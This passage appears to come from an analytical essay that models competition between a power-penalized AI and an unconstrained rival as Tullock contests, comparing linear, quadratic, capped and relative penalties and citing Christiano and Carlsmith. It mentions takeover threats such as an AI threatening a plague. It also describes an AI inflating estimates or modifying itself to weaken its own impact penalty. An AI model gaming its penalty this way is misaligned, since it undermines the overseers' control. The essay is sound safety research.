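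A power penalty breaks the symmetry even if R can copy everything U does, because R's objective makes it do less. If R starts ahead 99 to 1, with r = 1 and a κ of 1.1, the two sides are level after about 48 rounds, and R falls to 1 percent after another 48. The decline is slow at first. R still holds 91 percent after 24 rounds, halfway to parity, so an observer at that point might think its majority was safe.

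This result depends heavily on r being close to 1. At r = 1.1, R's lead is large enough to keep growing despite the penalty. At r = 0.5, a majority loses most of its lead even without a penalty, because the two sides converge on equal resources. Its share falls from 99 percent to 91, 76 and then 64 percent over three rounds. The majority could keep its 99 percent by splitting into 99 equal groups, since 100 equal competitors each keep 1 percent at any r for which they all take part.

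But at r = 1, a penalty is much more harmful if the restrained majority is divided. Suppose 99 restrained groups with 10 percent higher marginal costs (κ = 1.1) compete separately against one unconstrained rival the same size as each of them. The rival's share rises from 1 to 10 percent in the first round, which makes it about 11 times as large as any single group, and it takes 92 percent in the second. The 48-round figure applies only when the majority acts as one group.

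Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be that people might learn to build smart AIs without learning to align them, so that building one would help only those who want what such AIs want. Other failures come from asymmetries between the sides. An AI can threaten to release a plague that would kill humans but not itself. People may be easier to persuade of some values than others. A group with 1 percent of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half, and the majority could not copy the threat. Reckless agents can use risky strategies that cautious ones cannot, and AIs with explicit values may coordinate more easily.

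None of the eleven is a power penalty, but the last, that people care about things other than long-run influence, is close to one. Christiano writes that if the AI spends everything on influence and humans spend only a tenth of what they have, the AI might end up with 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. He treats this as a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged and that a majority might recover, for example by taxing savers. In the repeated model at r = 1, a one-time tenfold advantage for R's opponent harms R as much as 24 rounds at a κ of 1.1, but the penalty continues to harm R after that.

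Christiano concludes that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it might fail. He adds that a large coalition can often stop a minority from doing harm without copying it. Some of his critics accept most of his list but conclude that the assumption is false too often to be useful. Another objection is that copying doesn't help against a rival who strikes first, because the victim learns the strategy too late to use it.

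In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete even after people have solved the technical problem of aligning AI. He separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In a negative-sum dynamic, such as an arms race, every participant would prefer that everyone held back, so they have a reason to coordinate. When the strategy-stealing assumption fails, one side is at a disadvantage because of its values, and its rival has no reason to give up the advantage. The Tullock contest contains both problems, since each side would gain if both spent less, but only R would benefit from removing the effect of R's penalty.

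Carlsmith's main example is agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else would refuse to do this, and it could not bargain with the locusts, because burning resources is what they want. If the 1 percent speed advantage worked like a κ of 1.01 at r = 1, the locusts would take about 462 rounds to draw level with a side that began with 99 percent. He also lists moral constraints, such as a refusal to lie or steal, which handicap an agent in much the same way as a power penalty.

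He usually proposes preventing or limiting the competition by forbidding people to create such agents or restricting their growth. This frightens him too, because it could require oppressive control or bring stagnation, but he thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of it. How much locusts would win depends on facts nobody knows yet. If a galaxy is much easier to defend than to take, most resources stop being contested once somebody holds them, so a small disadvantage has little further effect.

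### When the disadvantage does not compound

R's decline at r = 1 requires its resources to depend entirely on what it won in the previous round. Suppose instead that winnings add to a stock that never wears out. Each side starts with 50, the prize is 100 each round, and the productivity of each side's effort is proportional to its stock. With a κ of 1.1, R still has about 43 percent of all resources after 24 rounds, compared with 9 percent in the basic model, because each new prize is a smaller part of the total. If a tenth of the stock wears out each round and the prize only replaces what was lost, R falls to 9 percent, but only after about 245 rounds. The basic model therefore suits assets that wear out quickly, perhaps including computer chips, better than it suits land.

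Income from outside the contest stops the decline. With r = 1, if each side also receives 12.5 percent of the prize's value from elsewhere in every round, R's share of the prize settles at 39 percent when κ = 1.1 and at 10 percent when κ = 2.

A growing prize can have a similar effect when the penalty is on the share R wins. Suppose λ is 9.1 and the prize starts at 100, which gives a κ of 1.1. If the prize grows by 10 percent a round and λ stays the same, κ falls towards 1 quickly enough for R's share to settle at 26 percent.

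The side that is behind does worse if each side can reinvest only what is left after its spending. The basic model carries forward everything a side wins, as if its effort came from some other source. With only the remainder reinvested, ρ becomes ρ² in the next round at r = 1 even without a penalty, because the weaker side spends as much as the stronger and wins less. With a κ of 1.1, R falls from half of the resources to 8 percent in five rounds instead of 24 or more. A majority of 99 percent, however, would increase its lead despite the penalty instead of falling to parity in 48 rounds. A side that spends too much might also drop out. In *Dynamic Contests With Bankruptcy*, Beviá and Corchón (2015) study a two-round contest in which a bankrupt contestant cannot enter the second round, and find that a relatively poor contestant borrows to fight when the future matters little to it.

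Resources may also not make effort more productive. *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (2020) models players who divide a fixed budget among a series of battles and cannot add to it by winning. In the paper's equilibrium for r = 1, each player spreads its budget in proportion to the battles' values. Its chance of winning is then the same in every battle, so a side with 45 percent of the total budget has a 45 percent chance of winning each one.

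The economist Jack Hirshleifer went further and argued that the poorer side often gains on the richer. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), he explains this by the poorer side's stronger incentive to fight, and finds that the richer side gains on the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough. Heley (2022) gives the model's equations in a later write-up, also titled *The Paradox of Power*. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. All production goes into a common pool, and the fighting efforts determine each side's share through Tullock's formula.

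Suppose one side has 70 units of resources and the other 30, r is 1, and each unit devoted to production adds one unit to the pool. In equilibrium, both sides put 25 into fighting. The richer side produces 45 and the poorer side 5, and each takes half of the 50. If the richer side fought harder, it would lose more in production than it could win from a rival that produces so little. The paradox doesn't hold in every case. If the split is 80 to 20 and r is 4, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and gets only about 15 percent of the pool, less than the 20 percent of resources it started with.

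In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side's effort is as productive as its rival's, and its objective contains no penalty. If resources worked this way for R, they would affect how much it could spend but not how effective each unit of effort was. As long as R could afford the effort it wanted in the basic Tullock contest, it would win a share of 1/(1 + κ^r) in every round, regardless of earlier results, so a share that was tolerable once would remain tolerable. Whether a small penalty is dangerous over many rounds therefore depends on whether past winnings make the next unit of effort more effective, as better chips or more data might, or only pay for it.

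Later work on Hirshleifer's model also finds that decisiveness determines whether rivals can coexist. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, concludes that a system in which everyone can seize and defend resources lasts only if returns to fighting diminish strongly and incomes stay above the minimum needed for survival. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, finds that this system breaks down when decisiveness exceeds 1, but can survive higher values when each side is a group whose members would rather leave the fighting to others. *Continuing Conflict*, which follows two groups fighting over a renewable resource over time, finds that the paradox of power corrects itself. That would make sense if the poorer side lost its extra reason to fight as it caught up.

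### Players who look ahead

It is a strong assumption that a capable AI considers only the current round. A side that expects its winnings to strengthen it in later rounds has a reason to fight harder now, and the stronger side has more reason to do so than the weaker one.

*Endogenous Strength in Conflicts* (Beviá and Corchón, 2010) solves a two-round contest between farsighted players with equal costs. Strength multiplies effort, as resources do in the model above. A player's strength in the second round is a·p + b, where p is its share in the first round, b is the strength it has regardless of that share, and a = 1 − 2b. Most of the results are for r = 1. When b is zero, the paper finds an "avalanche effect", in which the stronger player becomes stronger still. If players don't discount the future, the paper's formula implies that a player with two thirds of the total strength puts in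 1.78 times its rival's effort and takes 78 percent of the first round's prize. Players who looked only at the current round would put in equal efforts and divide the prize two to one.

Foresight therefore makes a penalty more harmful to R at r = 1. With κ = 1.1, equal starting strengths, b = 0 and no discounting, R gets 43 percent of the first prize and 41 percent of the second in this two-round contest. If the players were shortsighted, R would get 48 and 45 percent. U gains more than R from being strong in the second round, so it invests more in the first.

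The effect reverses when strength comes mostly from sources other than past winnings. Beviá and Corchón find that unequal players always move closer together if b is at least a quarter, which means that at least half of all strength comes from such sources. For smaller values of b, very unequal players still converge, but nearly equal ones may move apart. The players' shares of the prize never become more unequal between the rounds. Beviá and Corchón suggest that long conflicts tend towards a stalemate in which both sides keep spending to stay where they are, but say that a proof would need more than two rounds. Their players have equal costs, so the suggestion does not carry over to an R whose penalty applies every time.

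A weak R might also try less hard early on. In their model, a player whose rival is much stronger makes less effort in the first round than it would in a single contest. With b at zero and no discounting, this happens when the player has less than about 30 percent of the total strength. Above that share, the prospect of a second round makes it try harder.

Other models differ on what follows from a lead. Mehlum and Moene (2006), in *Fighting Against the Odds*, find that when the winner gains an advantage in later fights, the stakes rise and a very unequal struggle can be long and severe. U might then spend heavily against a weak R, instead of relaxing as it does in a single contest. Luo and Xie (2018), in *A Model of Rivalries With Endogenous Prize and Strength*, extend the model of Beviá and Corchón so that the size of the prize also depends on the players' actions. They find that the weaker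 player tries harder and partly catches up instead of falling further behind.

The experiment *Ruling the Roost* suggests that advantages also grow when real people compete and winners can build on their success. Groups of six competed repeatedly for prizes called chickens. Under a patronage rule that let winners build on their success, the top player won almost half of the chickens on average and the bottom player won 2 percent. Without the rule, the figures were 20 and 13 percent. Inequality under patronage was still less extreme than the theory predicted.

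### A contest with an end date

If the rounds stop, R can keep a useful share even under a penalty that would eventually reduce it to nothing. In the basic model with r = 1, if both agents start with equal resources, R's share after N rounds is 1/(1 + κ^N). The table gives the largest κ that leaves R with a third or a tenth in the last round.

| Number of rounds | R keeps a third | R keeps a tenth |
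| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.014 | 1.045 |
| 100 | 1.007 | 1.022 |

If both sides have a true cost of 1, designers who want R to keep a tenth could set an effort penalty of 8 for a single contest, 0.25 for ten rounds and about 0.02 for a hundred. They would also have to know how long a round is, meaning how long a side needs to turn its winnings into more effective effort. For example, 24 rounds would last 24 years if the winner needs a year to build a data centre each time, but two years if it can rent computing power and needs only a month.

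## Can greater capability or a different penalty offset the loss?

R can recover its whole share by being more capable than U if the penalty is on its effort, but if the penalty is on its effective power, R's share has a limit that no amount of capability can raise. Two penalties with different shapes can leave R with the same share of one prize but very different shares when the prize is larger or the contest more decisive.

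### Making up for an effort penalty

Under a penalty on raw effort, a capability advantage of a divides R's whole marginal cost by a, including the penalty. R's cost ratio drops from κ to κ/a, and for r up to 1 its share is

s = 1 / (1 + (κ/a)^r)

When R's capability advantage a equals κ, each side gets half the prize, however decisive the contest is. To get a given share below half, R needs a smaller advantage when the contest is less decisive. For example, if κ is 9, R needs an advantage of 4.5 to get a third of the prize at r = 1, but only 2.25 at r = 0.5.

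Even at parity, the penalty lowers R's payoff. Suppose the prize is 100, r and both true costs are 1, λ is 3 and a is 4. Both sides produce 25 units of effective effort and split the prize. R spends only 6.25 to produce its 25 units, so it keeps 43.75, while U keeps 25. Without the penalty, R with the same capability would win 80 percent of the prize and keep 64.

A partial advantage may achieve very little. Against ten unconstrained rivals at r = 1, an R with a κ of 2 makes no effort until its advantage a passes 1.8. At a = 2, its share reaches 9.1 percent, an equal split among the eleven. When winnings are reinvested at r = 1 and κ is 1.1, an advantage of 1.1 stops R's decline, but an advantage of 1.05 only slows it. R's share then falls below 10 percent after 48 rounds, compared with 24 rounds with no advantage.

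The organiser of a contest can give R the same kind of advantage through the scoring. Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, mention colleges that give bonus points to minority applicants and governments that favour small firms in procurement. In their model, the organiser multiplies each contestant's output by a weight. In a two-player Tullock contest, an organiser who wants to maximise total effort gives the weaker player a weight of (v₁/v₂)^r, where v₁ and v₂ are the stronger and weaker players' valuations. This makes the odds even. The weight multiplies x^r, not x, so it amounts to setting a equal to κ. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests*, reach a similar result when players don't initially know the prize's value. If both sides get the same information, a scoring rule that offsets their initial inequality maximises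 expected total effort.

These organisers want effort, and R's share rises only as a by-product. At a κ of 4, weighting R's effort to equalise the contest raises combined spending from 20 to 31.25. A sponsor of research would welcome that increase, but anyone who regards the spending as waste would object to it. An organiser who cares only about the winner's effort would help R less. Under a formula from Fu and Wu's 2018 paper, R's effort would count 2.4 times as much as U's instead of four times, and R would win 38 percent.

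### The ceiling under a penalty on effective power

If the penalty applies to effective power, κ is (c_R/a + λ)/c_U and can never fall below λ/c_U, however capable R is. At r = 1, R's share therefore stays below

1 / (1 + λ/c_U)

When λ is four times c_U, the ceiling is 20 percent. The table compares the two penalties when λ is 4 and true costs are 1.

| R's capability advantage | Share, penalty on effort | Share, penalty on effective power |
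| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 44.4% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 19.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% |

R still benefits a little from capability under the second penalty, because it spends less. For a prize of 100, its material payoff rises from 13.9 towards 20. R can reach parity only if λ is below c_U. It needs a capability advantage of 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9, and it never reaches parity when λ is 1 or more. The ceiling on R's chance of winning also depends on decisiveness. At a λ of 4, it is 33 percent when r is 0.5 and 12.5 percent in an all-pay auction.

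Designers who worry about R becoming too powerful have a strong reason to prefer the second penalty. An effort penalty restrains R less as R improves, so it is weakest for the most capable agents, the ones it is meant for. However, an effort penalty is easier to measure, because designers can track spending or computing time fairly directly but would have to estimate how much power R gets from them.

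A penalty on effective power shrinks R's share even when both sides improve equally. Suppose R and U both become four times as capable. Under an effort penalty, R's share stays the same. Under a penalty of 4 per unit of effective power, R's marginal cost becomes 4.25 and U's becomes 0.25, so κ rises from 5 to 17 and R's share falls from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. As technology advances, R's share keeps falling toward zero unless designers lower λ.

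A penalty on the share R wins does not cap that share. With a λ of 80 on a prize of 100, R still values the whole prize at 20, and a capable enough R can win it for much less. This penalty gives a κ of 5, so an advantage of 5 cancels it, and with an advantage of 45, R wins 90 percent.

### From effort to share

To compare differently shaped penalties, it helps to know what share R gets from a given effort. At r = 1, U's condition for its best effort is Vx/(x + y)² = c_U. Solving it for total effort gives

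x + y = √(Vx/c_U)

R's share is x divided by this total:

s = √(c_U·x / V)

The formula holds until x reaches V/c_U, where U gives up. It contains neither R's cost nor its penalty, so these affect R's share only by changing R's effort, provided U anticipates that effort correctly. For a prize of 100 and a c_U of 1, R needs 1 unit of effort for a tenth of the prize, 4 for a fifth and 25 for half.

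Fu and Wu use a related shortcut, first choosing each contestant's chance of winning and then working out which weights produce those chances. They can do this because, in their equilibrium condition, a contestant's effort depends only on its valuation and its own chance of winning. The condition also covers costs that rise faster than effort, as they do under a quadratic penalty.

R's own condition then determines its effort. Its marginal gain is Vy/(x + y)², which equals c_U(1 − s)/s by U's condition. With true costs of 1, R stops when this equals 1 plus the marginal penalty, or

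1/s = 2 + marginal penalty

A linear penalty λx has a marginal penalty of λ, so s is 1/(2 + λ). A quadratic penalty (λ/2)x² has a marginal penalty of λx. With a prize of 100, x is 100s², so s solves 1/s = 2 + 100λs².

| λ | Share, linear penalty | Share, quadratic penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.3% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.5% |

The quadratic penalty hurts R more than the linear one when λ is small and less when λ is large. The two are equally severe at the margin when x is 1, where R's share is 10 percent. That crossing point depends on the unit of effort, so the table doesn't show that either shape is harsher in general. The difference in how fast the shares fall is more robust. Once λ is large, doubling a linear penalty halves R's share, but a quadratic penalty has to be about eight times larger to do the same, because R can avoid most of it by keeping its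 effort small.

A cap on effort is a simpler penalty. Without a cap, an R with the same true costs as its rival would choose 25 units of effort, so it exerts as much effort as any lower cap allows. It gets 20 percent of the prize under a cap of 4 and 10 percent under a cap of 1.

### Linear penalties, quadratic penalties and caps

A fairer comparison starts from penalties that leave R with the same share. For a prize of 100 at r = 1, a linear penalty with λ = 3, a quadratic penalty with λ = 0.75 and a cap of 4 all leave R with 20 percent. Each of the other columns changes one feature of the contest and keeps the penalty the same.

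| Penalty on R's effort | Original contest | Prize of 400 | Four restrained agents, combined | r = 0.5 | All-pay auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, λ = 3 | 20% | 20% | 23.5% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Quadratic, λ = 0.75 | 20% | 13.5% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Cap of 4 | 20% | 10% | 40% | 36.9% | 0.08% |

When the prize is four times as large, the linear penalty lets R quadruple its effort to 16. Under the quadratic penalty R raises its effort only to 7.2, and under the cap it stays at 4 while U keeps adding effort. So the steeper penalties hold R back most when the stakes are highest. Designers may want that restraint for safety, but R's owners also have the most to lose at those stakes.

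The order reverses when there are several restrained agents, each with its own penalty. Four agents that can each spend 4 units have 16 between them, so together they take √(16/100), or 40 percent. Nine would take 60 percent. With a linear penalty of 3, no number of agents could take more than 25 percent. Armstrong and Levinstein list a similar known issue with low impact: a series of AIs could have a large impact together even if no single one does. They suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs, but call this a patch for one problem, not a guarantee that there are no others. In a contest, designers could apply one cap to the agents' combined effort.

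A cap hurts R most in the all-pay auction. U knows that R can't spend more than 4, so U can guarantee a win by spending slightly more. In equilibrium, R takes part only 4 percent of the time and wins 2 percent of the contests it enters. Designers who chose the cap at r = 1 expected R to keep a fifth of the prize, but in the all-pay auction it gets less than a thousandth.

A cap can also reverse the usual link between decisiveness and spending. Without a penalty, the two sides spend 50 in total at r = 1 and 100 in an all-pay auction. With R capped at 4, they spend 20 at r = 1 and only 4 in the auction. *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (Che and Gale, 1997) shows that a lower exponent can lead contestants to use up more of the prize's value. In the example only R has a limit, and total spending is lower in the auction because a decisive contest lets U defeat a limited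 rival while spending little.

Most research on caps is about rules that bind every contestant, and their effects can be quite different from those of a cap on one side. According to *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 2006), a rigid cap on lobbying intensifies competition because the stronger lobbyist can no longer outspend the weaker one. A cap on R alone has this effect only if R is the stronger side. If the sides are level or R is already behind, it widens the gap.

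Economists also disagree less than it first appears about whether a cap that binds everyone should be an outright limit or a charge on spending, because the answer depends on the aim. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, find that a charge always does better than a limit for an organiser who values both effort and the revenue from the charge, and that having no cap is best for effort alone. *Bid caps in large contests* finds that in large all-pay contests, rigid caps always reduce the contestants' total costs, whereas flexible caps have essentially no effect on them.

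Caps are also easy to evade if they cover only one kind of effort. Che and Gale model lobbyists who can replace money with their own effort when the law limits donations. Pastine and Pastine describe a result from this literature in which a limit on direct donations changes neither the policy nor the cost of lobbying, if lobbyists have less efficient ways to contribute and the politician has no preference between the policies. If R has a cap of 4 on its cheapest method but can also use an uncapped method that costs 1.3 per unit, it uses 4 units of the first and 14.9 of the second. Its chance of winning is then 43 percent, compared with 20 percent if it can use only the capped method.

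### Allowances and head starts

Designers might penalize only the power R has above a set allowance. An allowance smaller than the effort R would make under the full penalty doesn't change the contest. With a linear penalty of 3 and an allowance of 1, R still makes 4 units of effort and wins 20 percent of the time, because the fourth unit is still penalized. With an allowance of 9, R makes exactly 9 units and wins 30 percent of the time.

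In the second case, the exact value of λ hardly matters. At 9 units of effort, one more unit would gain R 2.33 and use 1 unit of real resources, so any λ above 1.33 keeps R at 9. A designer who set λ at 133 by mistake would get the same result. This improves on a plain linear penalty, under which the same mistake would cut R's share below 1 percent. The designer still has to choose the size of the allowance well, because one that is too generous removes the restraint. With an allowance of 25, R competes as if it had no penalty.

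An allowance provides no protection below its threshold. R has no reason to prefer using 2 units to using 9, or harmless uses to harmful ones. Armstrong and Levinstein point out the same weakness in one of their proposals, which exempts the AI's messages from the impact penalty so that the AI can be useful. The penalty then blocks other routes to influence, but the messages can still be very dangerous. An allowance set in units of raw effort also permits more effective power as R's capability grows. An R with four times U's capability would turn the 9 units into 36 units of effective power and win 60 percent, so designers who expect R to improve should define the allowance in effective power.

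A head start, which adds a fixed amount to R's output whatever R spends, has a similar threshold. With a linear penalty of 3 and a head start of 3, R cuts its effort from 4 to 1 and still wins 20 percent, so its material payoff rises from 16 to 19. Only a head start above 4 raises R's share, and parity requires a head start of 25, at which R makes no effort. An equalising weight, by contrast, makes R's effort more productive, so R increases it.

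This is why Fu and Wu conclude that an organiser who benefits from effort never needs head starts. The organiser could remove a head start and raise the contestant's weight until the odds were unchanged, and the contestant would then work harder. R's owners would usually want the reverse, since they would rather spend less to win a given share.

Head starts can also be used in contests of several battles, by crediting a player with wins in advance. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* finds that an organiser who wants the most total effort, and may treat the two players differently, should give any head start to the weaker one, though the best number of wins to credit may be zero. If the number of battles is odd and r is low enough for the result to apply, a rule that treats both players alike produces just as much total effort up to a cost ratio of about 7.39.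 An organiser free to favour an R with a κ of 4 might therefore get no more total effort by doing so.

### Penalties that relax as the rival grows

A fixed penalty applies however strong U is. An alternative is to charge R only for effort beyond U's. With equal true costs, each side then spends 25 and R keeps half the prize, whatever λ is. The penalty has an effect only when R would otherwise pull ahead. For example, if R's true cost is 0.5 and U's is 1, R would win two thirds of the prize without a penalty, but any λ of at least 0.5 limits it to half.

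The drawback of this penalty is that it sets no fixed limit on R's power. If the prize grows from 100 to 400, both sides raise their effort from 25 units to 100, and R's penalty never applies. People who expected R to be safe because it would stay small would get an agent as large as the largest unconstrained one.

A less drastic version penalizes R's effort, x, relative to U's effort, y, with a penalty of λx/y. For a prize of 100, a λ of 48 leaves R with 20 percent, because U's effort is 16 and each unit of R's effort then incurs a penalty of 3. When the prize is 400, U's effort is 96, the penalty per unit falls to 0.5, and R's share rises to 40 percent. R's effort rises from 4 to 64, whereas it would have reached only 16 under the linear penalty and stayed at 4 under the cap. R is therefore least restrained in the most intense contests, where mistakes probably do the most harm. If U faced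 the same kind of penalty, an increase in either side's effort would weaken the restraint on the other.

Penalties like these also depend on an estimate of U's effort, and R may be the one making it. In Armstrong and Levinstein's framework, the AI calculates its own penalty from its own probability estimates. They consider what would happen if the AI modified itself and changed how it makes those estimates. An AI committed to low impact should want to preserve that commitment, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring. In the example with a prize of 100, a penalty based on twice U's true effort would let R win 32 percent instead of 20. If R could influence the estimate, it would have a reason to exaggerate U's effort.

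Designers could have someone other than R measure U's effort, and could let the penalty relax only up to a fixed cap. With a prize of 400 and a cap of 16, R would stop at 16 units and win 20 percent, as under the linear penalty. The cap limits the damage from a bad estimate, but in an all-pay auction, a U that knew about the cap could again win almost everything by spending slightly more than 16.

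## Can accepting a penalty benefit the side that accepts it?

A penalty can leave R's owners with more than they would have had without one. At r = 1 this happens only if R was already the weaker side, U knows about the penalty, and the owners care about their material payoff and not about R's share.

### The best penalty for R's owners

Suppose R's designers choose κ before the contest, on behalf of owners who want the largest material payoff. Let r be 1 and U's marginal cost be 1. R's share is then s = 1/(1 + κ) and its effort is V·s², so its material payoff is

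V·(s − c_R·s²)

This is largest when s is 1/(2c_R), which means

κ = 2c_R − 1

R's true cost already accounts for c_R of this, so the best penalty on effort is λ = c_R − 1, the gap between the two sides' true costs.

With equal costs the gap is zero, and the owners do best with no penalty. But a small penalty reduces their payoff only slightly, because the payoff is almost flat near its peak. A κ of 1.2 reduces R's share from 50 to 45.5 percent but its material payoff by only 0.8 percent.

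If R's true cost is 1.5 and the prize is 100, then without a penalty R wins 40, spends 24 and keeps 16. With an effort penalty of 0.5, κ is 2, and R wins 33.3, spends 16.7 and keeps 16.7. R gives up 6.7 of the prize but saves 7.3 in spending. A penalty of 25 on the share R wins would have the same effect. The table gives the best effort penalty for other true costs, with values before and after the penalty.

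| R's true cost | Best penalty | R's share | U's effort | R's material payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 40% → 33.3% | 24 → 22.2 | 16 → 16.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 33.3% → 25% | 22.2 → 18.8 | 11.1 → 12.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 25% → 16.7% | 18.8 → 13.9 | 6.3 → 8.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 16.7% → 10% | 13.9 → 9 | 2.8 → 5 |

R gains because U, which is already ahead, puts in less effort. The weaker R was at the start, the larger its proportional gain. But the designers can set the penalty too high. With a true cost of 1.5, R is better off with any penalty below 1.25 than with none, and worse off with any penalty above 1.25.

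U gains far more than R does. In the example with a true cost of 1.5, U's material payoff rises from 36 to 44.4, while R's rises by only 0.7. That may be acceptable in a single contest, but if both sides reinvest their winnings, R's owners have strengthened their rival for little gain.

If R is the stronger side, the formula gives a negative penalty, which is a bonus for effort. With a true cost of 0.75, a bonus of 0.25 per unit of effort raises R's share from 57 to 67 percent and its material payoff from 32.7 to 33.3. The payoff rises because U, as the weaker side, reduces its effort when R increases its own. At r = 1, the owners of a stronger R therefore lose from any penalty.

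These results also depend on decisiveness. When r is above √2 (about 1.41), even a side with equal costs can gain from a visible penalty. In an all-pay auction for a prize of 100, where both sides have a true marginal cost of 1, R on average keeps nothing without a penalty and 12.5 with a κ of 2. But R would keep 25 with a bonus that lowered κ to 0.5, so an owner free to choose either would prefer the bonus.

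### What the rival has to see and believe

If U doesn't know about the penalty, R's owners lose by it, because its only effect is to move R away from its best effort. With a true cost of 1.5 and a hidden penalty of 0.5, U still puts in 24 units, R puts in 10.6, and R's material payoff falls from 16 to 14.8.

U also has to believe the penalty is real, and R's designers have a reason to bluff. If they announced the penalty but never installed it, and U reduced its effort to 22.2, R would put in 16.3 units and keep 17.9, more than the 16.7 it would keep with a real penalty. A sceptical U would therefore ignore the announcement. To get the benefit, R's designers would have to let U, or someone U trusts, inspect R's objective, and convince U that they won't retrain R afterwards.

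*Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) models a contest in which one contestant can commit to an effort before its rival chooses. A favourite commits to more effort than it would if both chose simultaneously, and an underdog commits to less. A visible penalty of the best size gives R's owners exactly what they would get by committing R's effort first, because in both cases they are choosing among U's possible replies.

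Baik and Shogren (1992), in a comment on Dixit's article, let the contestants also choose the order of moves. They found that the underdog moves first and the favourite waits. In the example with a true cost of 1.5, both would agree to this because each keeps the most when R, the underdog, commits first. U keeps 44.4 if R commits first, 37.5 if U commits first, and 36 if they choose simultaneously. R keeps 16.7, 6.3 and 16 in the same three cases. So U has no reason to avoid learning about R's penalty, and some reason to help R prove it.

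Economists also study this kind of commitment as delegation, in which an owner gives an agent an objective different from the owner's own to change how rivals behave. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applies this to firms whose owners choose their managers' incentives. Owners reward managers partly for sales when firms compete on quantity, which makes the managers more aggressive, but penalize sales when firms compete on price, which makes them less aggressive. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, whether a side benefits from a more or less aggressive agent depends on whether that side is ahead.

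Whether a penalty benefits R can therefore depend on what U's designers have done. Suppose both true costs are 1, but U's designers have given U a bonus of 0.5 per unit of effort. U now acts as if its cost were 0.5, and an R with no penalty wins a third of the prize, for a material payoff of 11.1. R's best penalty is again the gap in costs, here the 0.5 between R's true cost and the cost U acts on. This penalty raises R's material payoff to 12.5, although its share of the prize falls to a quarter.

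### Designers who want a larger share

R's share falls with every increase in κ, so designers who care only about share have no strategic reason to accept a penalty. They may, for example, want R to keep a blocking vote or enough computing power to matter later. Such designers would prefer the largest bonus they could install.

The coordinator that Díaz-García and colleagues study is a designer of this kind, since its payoff counts the share its subordinates win but not what they spend. It can't inflate every subordinate's valuation of the prize, because the valuations, weighted by effort, must average to the coordinator's own. With only one subordinate, that subordinate's valuation must equal the coordinator's. With several, the best valuations are proportional to the square roots of the subordinates' costs, so if the costs are equal, the coordinator tells each subordinate the prize's true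 value.

In one of the paper's examples, the prize is worth 1, the opponent's cost is 9 and the two subordinates' costs are 10 and 3. If both subordinates are told the prize's true value, they win 82 percent of it. The best design tells the higher-cost subordinate that the prize is worth 1.44 and the lower-cost one that it is worth 0.79, which raises their combined share to 91 percent. But by the paper's formulas, their combined payoff after costs falls from 54 to 42 percent of the prize. Understating the prize to the lower-cost subordinate is in effect a penalty, and it serves the coordinator's aim only because the other subordinate receives a bonus.

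Real costs can also benefit the side that bears them, though only in unusual contests. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) studies all-pay auctions in which one player's effort can change the prize's value to the other. In one example, an effort of e costs each player e², and both expect a payoff of zero. Efforts stay below 0.9, so a player that switched to a cost of e would face a higher cost for any positive effort. But that player would then expect a positive payoff if its high efforts reduced the prize's value to its rival enough.

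The switch works because it lowers the added cost of going from a moderate effort to a high one, even though it raises the total cost. The player therefore makes high efforts more often. These damage the prize for the rival, so the rival takes part less.

An ordinary effort penalty would not produce this result. Betto and Thomas prove that when both players value the prize the same way, the player with higher costs can come out ahead only if effort reduces the prize's value for the rival. They also show that this player never comes out ahead when one player's costs are a constant multiple of the other's, as they are when R has a linear penalty and linear true costs. The handicap in their model is also a real cost, whereas R's owners gain in the table only because the penalty is not a real cost.

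### When both sides accept a penalty

If both sides accept the same penalty, each still gets half the prize but puts in less effort. With a prize of 100, r = 1, true costs of 1 and an effort penalty of 1 on both, each side puts in 12.5 units instead of 25 and is left with 37.5. The next table gives the material payoffs when each side's owners decide separately whether to accept the penalty and the rival can see their decision.

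| | U has no penalty | U has the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R has no penalty | R 25, U 25 | R 44.4, U 22.2 |
| R has the penalty | R 22.2, U 44.4 | R 37.5, U 37.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by refusing the penalty, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both accepted than if both refused. When U accepts, R's owners keep 44.4 by refusing and 37.5 by accepting. When U refuses, they keep 25 by refusing and 22.2 by accepting.

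Heavier penalties increase both the benefit of an agreement and the temptation to leave it. With a penalty of 3 on each side, each gets 43.75, but a side that openly drops its penalty while the other keeps its own gets 64. Cheating secretly would bring less, about 56, because the rival would not reduce its effort. The agreement is therefore at risk even if each side can inspect the other perfectly. It is protected by the prospect that if one side withdraws, the other will too, which would return both to 25.

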